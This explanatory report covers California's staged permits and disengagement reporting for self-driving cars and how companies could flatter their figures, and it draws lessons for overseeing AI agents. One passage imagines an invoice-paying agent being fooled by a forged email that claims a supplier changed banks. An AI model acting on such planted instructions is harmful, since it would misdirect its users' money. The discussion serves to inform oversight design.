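# What self-driving car permits and disengagement reports teach about deploying AI agents in stages

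## Who regulates self-driving cars in California, and what is an AI agent?

A self-driving car steers, brakes and monitors the road by itself, at least in some places and conditions. California has let companies test such cars on public roads since 2014 with a trained person in the driver's seat, and since 2018 with no one in that seat. By September 2025, Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

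Nobody could prove beforehand that self-driving cars were safe enough, so California allowed them onto the road in stages and asked companies for data along the way. It has relied on three tools. Takeover counts record how often a human took control during testing because the system had failed or because safety required it. The rules called these takeovers disengagements, and companies reported them every year until the state dropped the requirement in April 2026. Staged permits let a company do more as it gains experience, from testing with a person at the wheel to selling rides with nobody at the wheel. Regulators use incident reports to learn about crashes and, more recently, other problems, such as a driverless car that stops in traffic and cannot continue.

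AI agents are AI systems that act on their own through other programs. They run code, send messages and sometimes move money. As with self-driving cars, the people who release them cannot prove beforehand that they are safe. California's record with those cars, including the parts that went badly, is one place to look for ways to handle this problem.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Driving automation has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes them by who drives and who keeps watch. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed continuously, but the human remains fully responsible for driving and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system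 does all the driving within a limited service area, and the people inside are passengers. A Level 5 car would drive itself on every road and in all conditions.

California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle starts at Level 3. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in the *Order to Adopt* that contains its 2026 regulations, counts a vehicle as autonomous if it can operate within its "operational design domain" without a person controlling or monitoring it. This domain, called the operating domain from here on, is the set of conditions the company designed the system for, including roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather. A Level 4 car that drives well in San Francisco may not be designed for a Sierra snowstorm, in which case its permit won't cover driving in one.

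The level describes what the system is built to do, regardless of who is in the car. The regulations still count a Level 4 prototype as an autonomous vehicle when an employee is watching from the driver's seat, but they don't count a Level 2 car driven by an attentive owner, although the two may look alike from outside.

This distinction has mattered most for Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving feature is a Level 2 system, as the California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026) explains, and in 2022 the DMV filed a complaint that the name misled buyers. A judge agreed in late 2025. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name, which satisfied the DMV, and went to court to have the ruling overturned. The company also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi", with a human in the driver's seat. It runs this service under the kind of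 permit a limousine company gets, which, according to the news site Electrek (2026), requires none of the safety reporting or quarterly filings that Waymo owes the state. A company's reporting duties therefore depend heavily on the level of its system, and two services that feel similar to a customer can produce very different amounts of evidence.

Three human roles recur in the rules. The safety driver, whom the regulations call an "autonomous vehicle test driver", sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, supervises it and must be able to take control immediately. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time from somewhere else, over a communication link. A remote assistant can give the car information or a new goal but does not steer. For example, if a film crew has half closed a street and the car cannot determine how to proceed, the assistant can give it a different route, and the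 car then carries out the maneuver itself.

"Driverless" therefore means that no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving, though humans may still be involved remotely. Remote staff need a driver's license, but the DMV told the California Assembly Transportation Committee that a foreign license is enough, so the person advising a car in Los Angeles may be in another country.

### Who decides what

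The DMV decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing, and for deployment, which means general use outside testing. In March 2026, by the California Senate Transportation Committee's count, 30 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, six to test without one, and three to deploy. An applicant for deployment must name the operating domain and get approval before extending it to new areas. The DMV must also be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The regulations don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington pointed out, so the department has to use a good deal of judgment.

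To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and other charter carriers. Since 2018, the CPUC's pilot programs have let companies give free rides in test vehicles (*Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) made it possible for companies to charge fares. The commission requires the matching DMV permit and relies on it for the initial safety of the vehicle instead of examining the driving again. For driverless service, it also requires a passenger safety plan explaining how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a human during the trip, what the company will do about a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle, and how the service will accommodate riders who are blind or use wheelchairs.

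Both the DMV and the CPUC reviewed Waymo's most recent expansion. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a new vehicle model and a larger operating domain covering more of Northern and Southern California. Waymo sent the CPUC a revised safety plan in January 2026. The commission's staff asked for more about unaccompanied minors and about what happens to riders during a major disruption, then approved the plan on August 14, 2026, in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). For almost nine months, Waymo had the DMV's permission to deploy its cars in the new areas but could not sell rides there because it lacked the CPUC's approval.

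NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles but, unlike the two state agencies, does not license individual companies to drive. Manufacturers test their own products and certify that they comply. NHTSA oversees automated driving mainly once vehicles are on the road. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes, some within five days, and NHTSA describes these reports as a primary source of information about possible defects. The order also covers Level 2 systems, so it applies to Tesla's driver assistance even where the state's reporting rules do not.

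One crash shows how the state and federal roles divide. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV, which decides whether a company may drive in California, withdrew Pony.ai's permit. NHTSA investigated the fault and found that tiny rounding errors had caused the software to misjudge the car's location and shut down less than three seconds before the impact. The company had already corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted that as the remedy in a recall of three vehicles, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

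Cities have the least formal power. Before the CPUC's 2020 decision, transport agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco proposed requiring companies to get a local government's explicit approval before charging fares in its area. The CPUC refused because it expected conflicting local rules and did not want municipalities to hold a "veto power". A 2024 bill that would have let local governments regulate the cars individually also failed. The R Street Institute welcomed that outcome in *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, arguing that a company would struggle to follow a separate law in every city of a metropolitan area.

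San Diego's transit agency raised the matter again in 2026, when it protested against Waymo's expansion. It worried about stalled cars blocking its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 that had left many Waymo vehicles stopped in the street. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether such a service comes to them. The CPUC's staff ruled these arguments out of scope, so the agency had no influence over the decision. The staff said that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road, and that local control was a policy question for a separate rulemaking, which was still open that August. Both answers follow from how California divides regulation between the two agencies.

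Local authorities have some powers. A company needs an airport's own authorization before it can carry passengers there. Police officers can report a driverless car's traffic violation in a notice to the manufacturer, but the notice carries no set penalty. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-go zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out of it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). None of these powers lets a city decide whether a service may operate on its ordinary streets.

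In March 2026, Congress was considering the SELF Drive Act, a bill that would override state and local rules for autonomous vehicles, including those of the DMV and the CPUC.

### What an AI agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers a workable one: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Tools let a language model act directly instead of only producing text that a person has to read and act on.

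An agent that pays a company's invoices might receive an email from a packaging supplier with a bill for $1,840. The agent opens the email, looks up the matching order in the accounting program, checks the warehouse records to see whether the boxes arrived, instructs the bank to pay, and writes back to the supplier. Each step involves at least one tool call, in which the model outputs a request in a set format and another program carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which then produces the next request.

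A permission sets in advance what the agent can do. The company might let it read the accounting program but not change anything there, and let it pay only suppliers already on file, up to $2,000 a bill. An approval is a human's consent to one action. For example, a clerk sees a $1,840 payment waiting and clicks to release it. Many agents also have a setting called auto-approve, which lets them act without waiting for the click. If the clerk stops a payment, corrects it or finishes the job by hand, that counts as an intervention. The agent could make a costly mistake by paying the same bill twice, or by acting on a forged email saying that the supplier has changed banks.

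### Why compare the two

In both fields, people are gradually checking less of what the machine does. Companies logged more than nine million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. For agents, some of the best figures come from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

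These numbers come from one company's product, which is used mostly for writing software. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they had not simply stopped supervising it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A safety driver works in roughly the same way, watching the car drive and taking over when necessary. This is a reasonable way to supervise if the person is really watching and can act in time.

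Self-driving cars and AI agents also both reach the public before anyone can fully show that they are safe. Serious harm is rare in both cases, so it takes a lot of use to measure how often it happens. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven over 127 million miles across the country. The company reported 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers have. Critics pointed to two recorded deaths over that distance, which they put at nearly double the human rate per mile. The California Senate Transportation Committee concluded that the numbers were still too small to say whether Waymo was safer than a human driver on average. That seems right for deaths, since one fewer would have halved the fatality rate. Injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster.

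Testing an agent before release has the same problem. Anthropic contrasts its data from actual use with capability tests, which take place in an idealized setting where nothing the model does has real consequences. In its sample of nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic often could not tell what a call had led to, or even whether a financial trade had really gone through. A trial on a few hundred old bills would show whether the invoice agent can match an order to a payment. It would be a much weaker test of how often the agent will accept a good forgery, because few of the old bills are likely to be forged, and people who write new forgeries may know that an agent will read them.

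## What does a disengagement rate measure?

A disengagement rate is the number of disengagements a company reported, divided by the miles its test cars drove autonomously. The California DMV published both numbers every year, so anyone could calculate the rate, and news sites used it to rank companies. The DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The rate depends on how well a car drives, but also on where the company tests, how its safety drivers behave and what it decides to count as a disengagement.

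### What companies had to file

Until April 2026, companies had to report a switch to human control if the car or a person had detected a failure of the self-driving technology, or if safety required the safety driver to take control at once. For driverless test cars, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required switching the technology off. This definition, from the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, excluded routine switches. If a driver took the wheel to park at the depot after a shift and everything was working, the company didn't have to report it. A takeover because a cyclist was wobbling was harder to classify, because someone at the company had to decide whether safety had required it.

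Companies filed reports by January 1 covering the twelve months to the end of November. The California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), had one row for each disengagement. The company entered the date, the vehicle, the type of place (such as a street, freeway or parking facility) and whether the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. It also had to describe the cause plainly enough for a non-technical reader, including any weather, traffic or roadworks that contributed. A separate section listed the autonomous miles each vehicle drove each month.

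Companies did not have to split those miles by type of road, so a reader could count the disengagements on streets and on freeways but could not calculate a rate for either. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) of the US Department of Transportation found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that about 60% of disengagements happened on streets in 2022 and 24% in 2023. The cars may have become better at driving on streets, or the companies may have tested less on them, but the filings don't contain enough information to tell which.

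The reports left out driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states and with systems below Level 3. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, so when a company moved from testing to commercial service, the figures no longer included its most mature driving.

### The published rates

Waymo's reported disengagement rate fell each year from 2017 to 2020. It was 0.18 per 1,000 miles in 2017, 0.09 in 2018, and 0.076 in 2019, or one every 13,219 miles, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. For the 2020 reporting year, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists averages of about 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo, about 28,520 for Cruise, and 2.37 for Toyota.

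The gap between Waymo and Toyota is so wide that it probably reflects some real difference in the maturity of the two systems. But Waymo's lead over Cruise rested on very few events. Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles and Cruise had 27 in 770,049, so two more for Waymo would have put it behind Cruise.

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had a lower disengagement rate than Waymo in 2019, with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or about one every 18,000 miles. The year before, its cars had averaged one every 205 miles. Better driving is unlikely to account for all of this almost ninetyfold improvement, which came in a single year from a fleet of four cars.

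### Three factors in one number

It helps to write the reported rate as a product:

*reported disengagements per mile = difficult situations per mile × chance that the safety driver steps in × chance that the company classes the event as reportable*

The first factor depends mostly on the route. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora, asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry and nearly empty area were comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. The software can go wrong when it meets construction zones, double-parked vans or people crossing against the light, and a company's cars can meet many or few of these depending on where it sends them.

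Software quality has its largest effect on the second factor, since a driver has less reason to intervene when the car is driving well. But drivers also differ in temperament and in the instructions they are given. Khan and colleagues found that humans initiated 86% of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, often out of caution, because companies had told them to take over if they had any doubt. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, said that its drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Aurora kept a separate internal count of "policy" disengagements, in which the driver takes over before a situation that the system cannot yet handle. When the car initiates the handover, the decision depends on a threshold in the software instead of the driver's judgment, and engineers can change that threshold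 in an update.

The third factor is how the company interprets the rules. Khan and colleagues point out that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and disregarded cases where the outcome would have been harmless.

To see how these factors combine, suppose two fleets run identical software and drive 100,000 miles each. Fleet A tests downtown with cautious drivers, and its company reports half of their takeovers. Fleet B tests in quieter suburbs with more relaxed drivers, and its company reports a quarter of theirs.

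| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult situations per 1,000 miles | 20 | 8 |
| Difficult situations in 100,000 miles | 2,000 | 800 |
| Chance that the driver steps in | 10% | 5% |
| Takeovers | 200 | 40 |
| Chance that the company reports a takeover | 50% | 25% |
| Reported disengagements | 100 | 10 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Fleet B looks ten times better than Fleet A, although both run the same software. None of the three differences between them is extreme, but their factors of 2.5, 2 and 2 multiply to 10. If Fleet B switched to worse software that made its drivers step in twice as often, it would still look five times better than Fleet A.

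Someone who sees only the last row cannot tell how well the software performs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, listed much the same unrecorded influences: road type, drivers' readiness to intervene, the threshold for automatic handovers and reporting practice. They thought a company with full access to its own test data could correct for some of these, but the public could not.

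### Why a falling rate need not mean safer cars

Comparing a company with its own past avoids part of this problem if its routes, drivers and reporting rules stay roughly the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argued in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that even then a falling rate is not evidence of safety. They accepted that many disengagements are near misses and that engineers should study them, but they objected to treating the trend as a measure of how dangerous the car is.

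They first argue that a disengagement count depends on the driver as well as the car. It includes false alarms, where a nervous driver takes over from a car that would have managed. It also misses dangers that neither the car nor the driver noticed and that caused no harm only by luck. The balance between these errors can shift as the software improves. A driver who rarely needs to intervene may watch less closely, or may be slower to believe that the car is about to make a mistake.

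Suppose a fleet's software creates 100 dangerous situations in a year, and alert safety drivers catch 98 of them. An update cuts the number to 50, but the drivers have come to trust the car and catch only 45. If the company reports every catch and the fleet drives the same distance, its disengagements fall from 98 to 45, while the dangers that nobody caught rise from two to five. The new software would be safer than the old if both ran without a driver, but the test cars on public roads, which do have drivers, have become more dangerous. If the software had not improved and the drivers had merely relaxed, catching 80 of the original 100, the reported rate would still have dropped by almost a fifth.

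It is unclear whether this has happened on a large scale. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) describes a study of the reports up to 2019, which found that automatic disengagements became rarer with experience while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent. The study attributed this to a continuing lack of trust in the cars. That is some evidence against widespread complacency in those years, though industry-wide figures could hide complacency at a particular company.

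The second argument is that a trend can point downward over several years even though some updates made the car worse. Safety today depends on the version now on the road, but a forecast based on earlier versions will not change until the new one starts to fail. By then the cars may have been driving with the fault for some time. Machine learning makes this more worrying because engineers have a limited ability to verify in advance how a retrained system will behave.

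Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much an old version's record can reduce the testing a new version needs. In their example, a company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the old version has driven about 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the company needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs around 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs around 170 million. The requirement rises so steeply because they assume the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. Other starting beliefs would give different numbers, but here even 1% doubt requires nearly as many miles as Waymo had ever driven on public roads when the paper appeared, a little over 20 million.

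The trend can still help the company plan road tests. The same researchers had fitted reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that the models forecast future disengagements well.

### Four mismatches

After California had dropped the metric, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argued more generally, in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, that data collected to monitor a system can be accurate and still be the wrong data for comparing it with another. They describe four ways such comparisons go wrong.

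A disengagement rate measures how often control switches to a human, but people wanted to know whether the cars were safe. This gap between what is counted and what people want to know is called a construct mismatch. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Waymo suggesting that about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. Companies with similar disengagement rates can also have very different crash rates. Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates were within 10% of each other in 2019, but *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports 67 crashes per million test miles for Cruise and 15 for Waymo from 2015 to 2019. Those crash rates are also flawed as a comparison, partly because the two companies tested in different places.

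Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. The DMV's reports included miles driven, which made them more informative than a count of incidents alone. But miles are a crude measure of exposure, because a mile past a school at three in the afternoon offers many more chances to fail than a mile of empty freeway. A rate per unprotected left turn or per pedestrian encountered would measure exposure better. Embark, a self-driving truck company, stopped publishing its disengagement rate for 2019 and said it would use measures based on the scenarios its trucks encountered.

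The domain mismatch limits how far a result extends. Two fleets might make the same number of left turns per mile, but one drives in all weather and the other only on dry days. Even a perfectly measured rate for the second fleet would apply only to dry days. Lin and colleagues treat the conditions as part of the claim, so a company that wants to make a claim about rain has to collect evidence in rain.

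Data capture, the last of the four, involves choosing which events to log, how to define them and what to do about missing information. Here, the company whose performance was in question made those choices. Lin and colleagues want the company to disclose its definitions and methods, and they want outsiders to be able to check the result. They do not conclude that regulators should exclude companies from the process, because the company usually holds the only complete logs.

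The DMV could have fixed some of these mismatches within the old system. Reporting miles by road type would have reduced the exposure and domain problems, and a stricter definition of disengagement, with spot checks, would have improved data capture. The construct mismatch is harder to fix because the figures describe the car and the human together as long as a human is there to take over. Lin and colleagues offer a way to think about such data, but they don't measure how much each mismatch distorted the rates. Their remedy is a written specification linking each claim to the evidence it needs, which they say still has to be worked out in practice.

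### What the reports were good for

One defense of the metric is that the public had few alternatives. According to Claims Journal (2020), it was the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public in 2020. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on whatever each company chose to publish.

The requirement also covered every company with a testing permit, including those with embarrassing results. The DMV revoked the permits of two companies, Roadstar.AI and Xmotors.AI, in February 2020 for failing to file, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. Five years later every company met the deadline, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. The coverage still had a large gap. Tesla held a permit but reported no testing in 2020, and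 it did not have to report data on its customers' Level 2 cars.

Outsiders could also use the reports to follow one company over time. Waymo (2019) presented the halving of its rate between 2017 and 2018 as progress, but in 2020 it told the public that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Harder routes or a new vehicle could explain that drop, so it does not prove that Nuro's cars became more dangerous. But it is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed, and outsiders know about it only because of the reports.

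Researchers have found the descriptions of causes useful. Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports and found that problems predicting what other road users would do were the most common, at about 24% of disengagements with a known cause, followed by problems planning the car's own path, at 21%. Ward separately studied the 2023 reports and also found many cases in which a wrong prediction led to a poor plan. Earlier work that Song and colleagues reviewed matched the reports against crash records up to 2017 and found about one crash for every 178 disengagements.

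However, the descriptions often gave little detail. Companies reused stock phrases, and only 4% of the descriptions in the 2022 and 2023 reports were distinct. Apple filed 73% of all disengagements in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so the industry-wide percentages depend heavily on one company's test program and wording. An earlier study covering 2014 to 2018 had to discard about 147,000 of roughly 160,000 disengagements because two companies had described every human-initiated one as "operator takeover". Khan and colleagues proposed that companies use a shared list of causes and describe the driving scenario, road and traffic consistently.

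## How can companies make their disengagement figures look better?

A company can improve its disengagement rate without improving its car by narrowing what it counts, sending its cars to easier roads, encouraging safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, or operating under rules that require no report. In several of the documented cases, the company told the regulator or a reporter what it was doing and could point to wording in the rules that arguably allowed it, although critics sometimes call all of these practices gaming. There is little proof of deliberate manipulation, partly because the reports left out the details that would have exposed it.

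### Redefining the event

Apple changed its definition of a disengagement partway through the period covered by its first report. AppleInsider describes the letter that Apple sent to the DMV with the report in December 2018. Until June of that year, Apple counted every time a driver took over and every time the software handed back control. The count was very high because drivers were told to take over at construction zones, when an emergency vehicle approached, and whenever else they thought it necessary. From July, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

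| Period | What Apple counted | Events | Autonomous miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | All takeovers and software disengagements | 76,557 | 24,604 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | "Important" disengagements only | 28 | 56,135 | 2,005 |
| Published rate for 2018 | A mixture of the two | about 69,500 | 79,745 | 1.1 |

MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* compared one disengagement every 1.1 miles with one every 2,005. That difference, a factor of about 1,800, understates how much the rate fell under the new definition, because the 1.1 figure includes miles driven after the change. It comes from Apple's published rate of 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Apple's cars drove about 70% of the miles behind that rate after the change, with only 28 disengagements. Before the change, they averaged about three disengagements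 a mile. The published rate made Apple look like the worst performer in California, and it would have been even higher under the old definition.

Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the redefinition, because the two definitions were applied to different miles. Apple gave no total for takeovers after June 2018 and no "important" count before July, and the software and routes may have changed too. Still, better driving can hardly explain a fall from three events a mile to one every 2,005 miles that began when Apple changed how it counted.

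The change also made the following year's result hard to interpret. For 2019, Apple reported 63 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or one about every 120 miles, according to Hawkins in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. That is roughly a hundred times better than the published rate for 2018, but about 17 times worse than the rate for the second half of that year. The second comparison is fairer if Apple kept focusing on important disengagements, as it had told the DMV it expected to do.

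Apple had asked for a narrower definition well before it adopted one. In a letter to the DMV, Apple (2017) complained that inconsistent reporting had led to media coverage that confused the public. It proposed counting only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. Companies would have left out planned tests, construction zones that the driver had been trained to handle, software faults that did not affect safe operation, and drivers' discretionary decisions to take over. Apple's example of a discretionary decision was taking over because another vehicle seems to be approaching too quickly, which many people would consider a safety takeover.

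In the same letter, Apple objected to a proposed requirement to describe what would have happened without the takeover, because this called for speculation. Apple's own category a year later required similar speculation, since someone had to decide which situations "might have" ended badly without a takeover.

Apple told the DMV about both methods and gave the figures from each, so the case is closer to a dispute over definitions than to concealment. But its new threshold appears narrower than the rule, which covered any disengagement caused by a failure of the technology, whether or not it could have led to danger. Apple had logged 36,359 software disengagements before July 2018. They probably continued after that, but outsiders could no longer see how many there were.

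### Reading the cause narrowly

In November 2017, someone in San Francisco wrote on Twitter that a Cruise test car named Pickle had run a red light. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* reports that, according to Cruise, the light turned red while the car was crossing the crosswalk, and the safety driver took control and continued through the intersection to avoid blocking it.

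Cruise reported four disengagements for that month and left this one out because, it said, the system had not failed and immediate safety had not required disengaging. This is a possible reading of the rule, which referred to taking "immediate manual control" for safe operation. However, a car that needs a human to get it off a crosswalk has arguably failed at part of the driving task. The public heard about the incident only because a bystander posted about it.

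Cruise reported 105 disengagements in 131,671 miles that year, so one more event would have changed its rate by less than 1%. The number of similar events Cruise left out matters more. For November 2016, the company had reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco, and it declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. A person involved in the testing told The Information, a technology news site, that one car would normally have four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles. Even at four per 100 miles, Cruise would have had about 90 that month.

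This allegation is far more serious than the one about the crosswalk, and if it is true, a vague rule hardly excuses Cruise. But its only source is one unnamed person. Cruise had also limited its list to disengagements from what it called "planned tests", so part of the gap could come from driving that it considered outside the report.

Some differences in how companies count disengagements look innocent. Nissan, for example, did not count those at the start or end of a drive, while Nvidia did. Other cases are hard to judge because the descriptions give so little detail. The law firm Fenwick (2020) pointed out that a "planned" disengagement could mean that engineers had created a fault on purpose to see how the car reacted, or that the software was so immature that the company expected it to fail.

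### Replaying takeovers in a simulator

In its 2016 report, quoted in Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*, Waymo wrote that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It also trained its drivers to take control in many situations where safety did not strictly require it. Waymo's published rate for 2018 works out to a little over 100 disengagements for the year, so the company must have left nearly all such switches out of its filing.

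One of its methods was to replay takeovers in a simulator. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, defended this in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). A raw count treats all takeovers alike, but many turn out to be unnecessary. In other cases the car would have made a harmless mistake, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody nearby. In a few it would have hit something, with consequences ranging from a light touch to a death.

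The result depends heavily on which takeovers the company chooses to report. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines a company that reports a takeover only when its simulator predicts that the car would otherwise have crashed. Leaving a takeover out seems fair if the car would have passed a pedestrian with 10 or 20 feet to spare, but the company would also leave it out if the car would have missed by an inch. The simulator also has to predict how the pedestrian would have moved, and the company that runs it benefits whenever it predicts no collision. If it does so for nine takeovers out of ten, the company's reported miles per disengagement rise tenfold.

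The rule covered takeovers that safe operation "requires", and simulation is a defensible way to decide whether a takeover was required. Unlike counting every takeover, it lets drivers act on the slightest doubt without making the company look bad. But outsiders could not see the discarded cases or check the threshold for discarding them. Companies can publish this kind of information, as Waymo did for its Phoenix-area cars. For 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, it disclosed 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and 29 more that its simulations predicted would have happened if the drivers had not taken over. California's annual form did not ask for anything similar.

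### Choosing where to drive

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Hawkins that a company could get a good rate by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and doing its real testing elsewhere. Suppose a company drives 10,000 city miles with one disengagement every 500 miles, or 20 in total. It then drives 90,000 freeway miles with one every 10,000 miles, which adds nine more. Its overall rate goes from one every 500 miles to one every 3,448, even though its software is no better. A reader could not work out the separate city and freeway rates from the filings.

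The reports also left out testing on private roads and in other states. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become hubs for testing partly because they did not require companies to disclose results. Uber moved its tests to Arizona after losing a dispute with California over whether it needed a permit, but it was trying to avoid California's regulation as a whole and may not have been concerned about disengagement figures.

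A disengagement rate reveals little when most of a company's testing happens elsewhere, as Tesla's filings show. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles in 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Nearly all of them came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. For 2019, it reported no disengagements in a single 12.2-mile demonstration run around its Palo Alto headquarters. Tesla told the DMV that this was one demo run, so it wasn't disguising anything, but the change from one disengagement every three miles to none is not a useful measure of its progress.

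The evidence that companies picked routes to improve their rates is mostly secondhand. Jalopnik reported that Kyle Vogt of Cruise said the metric was pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier environments. Fenwick reported that some in the industry accused competitors of gradually making their miles easier to make their results look like progress. Neither report names a company that did this. Vogt also had a stake in this, because Cruise tested in San Francisco and wanted credit for it. In 2017 he had claimed that a minute of testing there was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs.

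Cruise's choice of city is evidence that not every company sought easy miles. A company's California disengagement rate can also make it look worse than it is. Jack Stewart, a transportation reporter quoted by Fenwick, described a company that tests a buggy new version of its software in California, near its engineers, while its commercial service runs smoothly in Arizona.

### Discouraging safety drivers from stepping in

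Koopman worries most about how the metric affects safety drivers. Cautious drivers take over more often, which raises the count, so a company whose next round of funding depends on the rate has a reason to want them to wait a little longer. Koopman does not accuse companies of doing this intentionally. He expects the pressure to influence borderline cases, where people can persuade themselves that waiting is probably safe enough.

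He imagines a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver knows that the company wants good numbers, sees no cross traffic and lets the car go. Nobody is hurt and the company has no disengagement to report, although the car has made a serious mistake.

Discouraging takeovers is more dangerous than changing a definition, which alters only the record of a test. The safety driver is there to protect everyone else on the road. An unnecessary takeover does little harm, while a late one could kill someone, yet avoiding either one improves the company's rate. The duty to report crashes gives companies a reason to encourage prompt takeovers, but a driver may wait too long many times before a crash happens. Koopman therefore recommended that states stop requiring disengagement reports and ask instead for data on how safely companies conduct their road tests.

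Chris Urmson of Aurora described the same "odd incentive" in an interview reported by Claims Journal and said drivers would feel pressure when deciding whether to disengage. He knew how such programs worked because he had led Google's self-driving team, but he was also arguing against the metric at the time.

Other evidence suggests that companies encouraged caution. Waymo and Apple both told the DMV that their drivers took over proactively, and Khan and colleagues found similar instructions in later reports. These are the companies' own descriptions, though Apple's three disengagements a mile make its account easy to believe. There is no public case of a company ordering its drivers to hold back from taking over. Subtler pressure would be hard to detect from outside, and it could change the figures by affecting only a few decisions. Cruise reported only 68 disengagements for 2019, so seven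 fewer borderline takeovers would have cut its rate by about a tenth.

### Staying outside the category

A company has no disengagements to report if its cars do not legally count as autonomous. Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in the Bay Area, for example, uses Level 2 cars and runs on a limousine-type permit. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* (2026) reports that Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, compared the service to an Uber driver using a driver-assistance feature and said the person in the seat is "not a safety driver."

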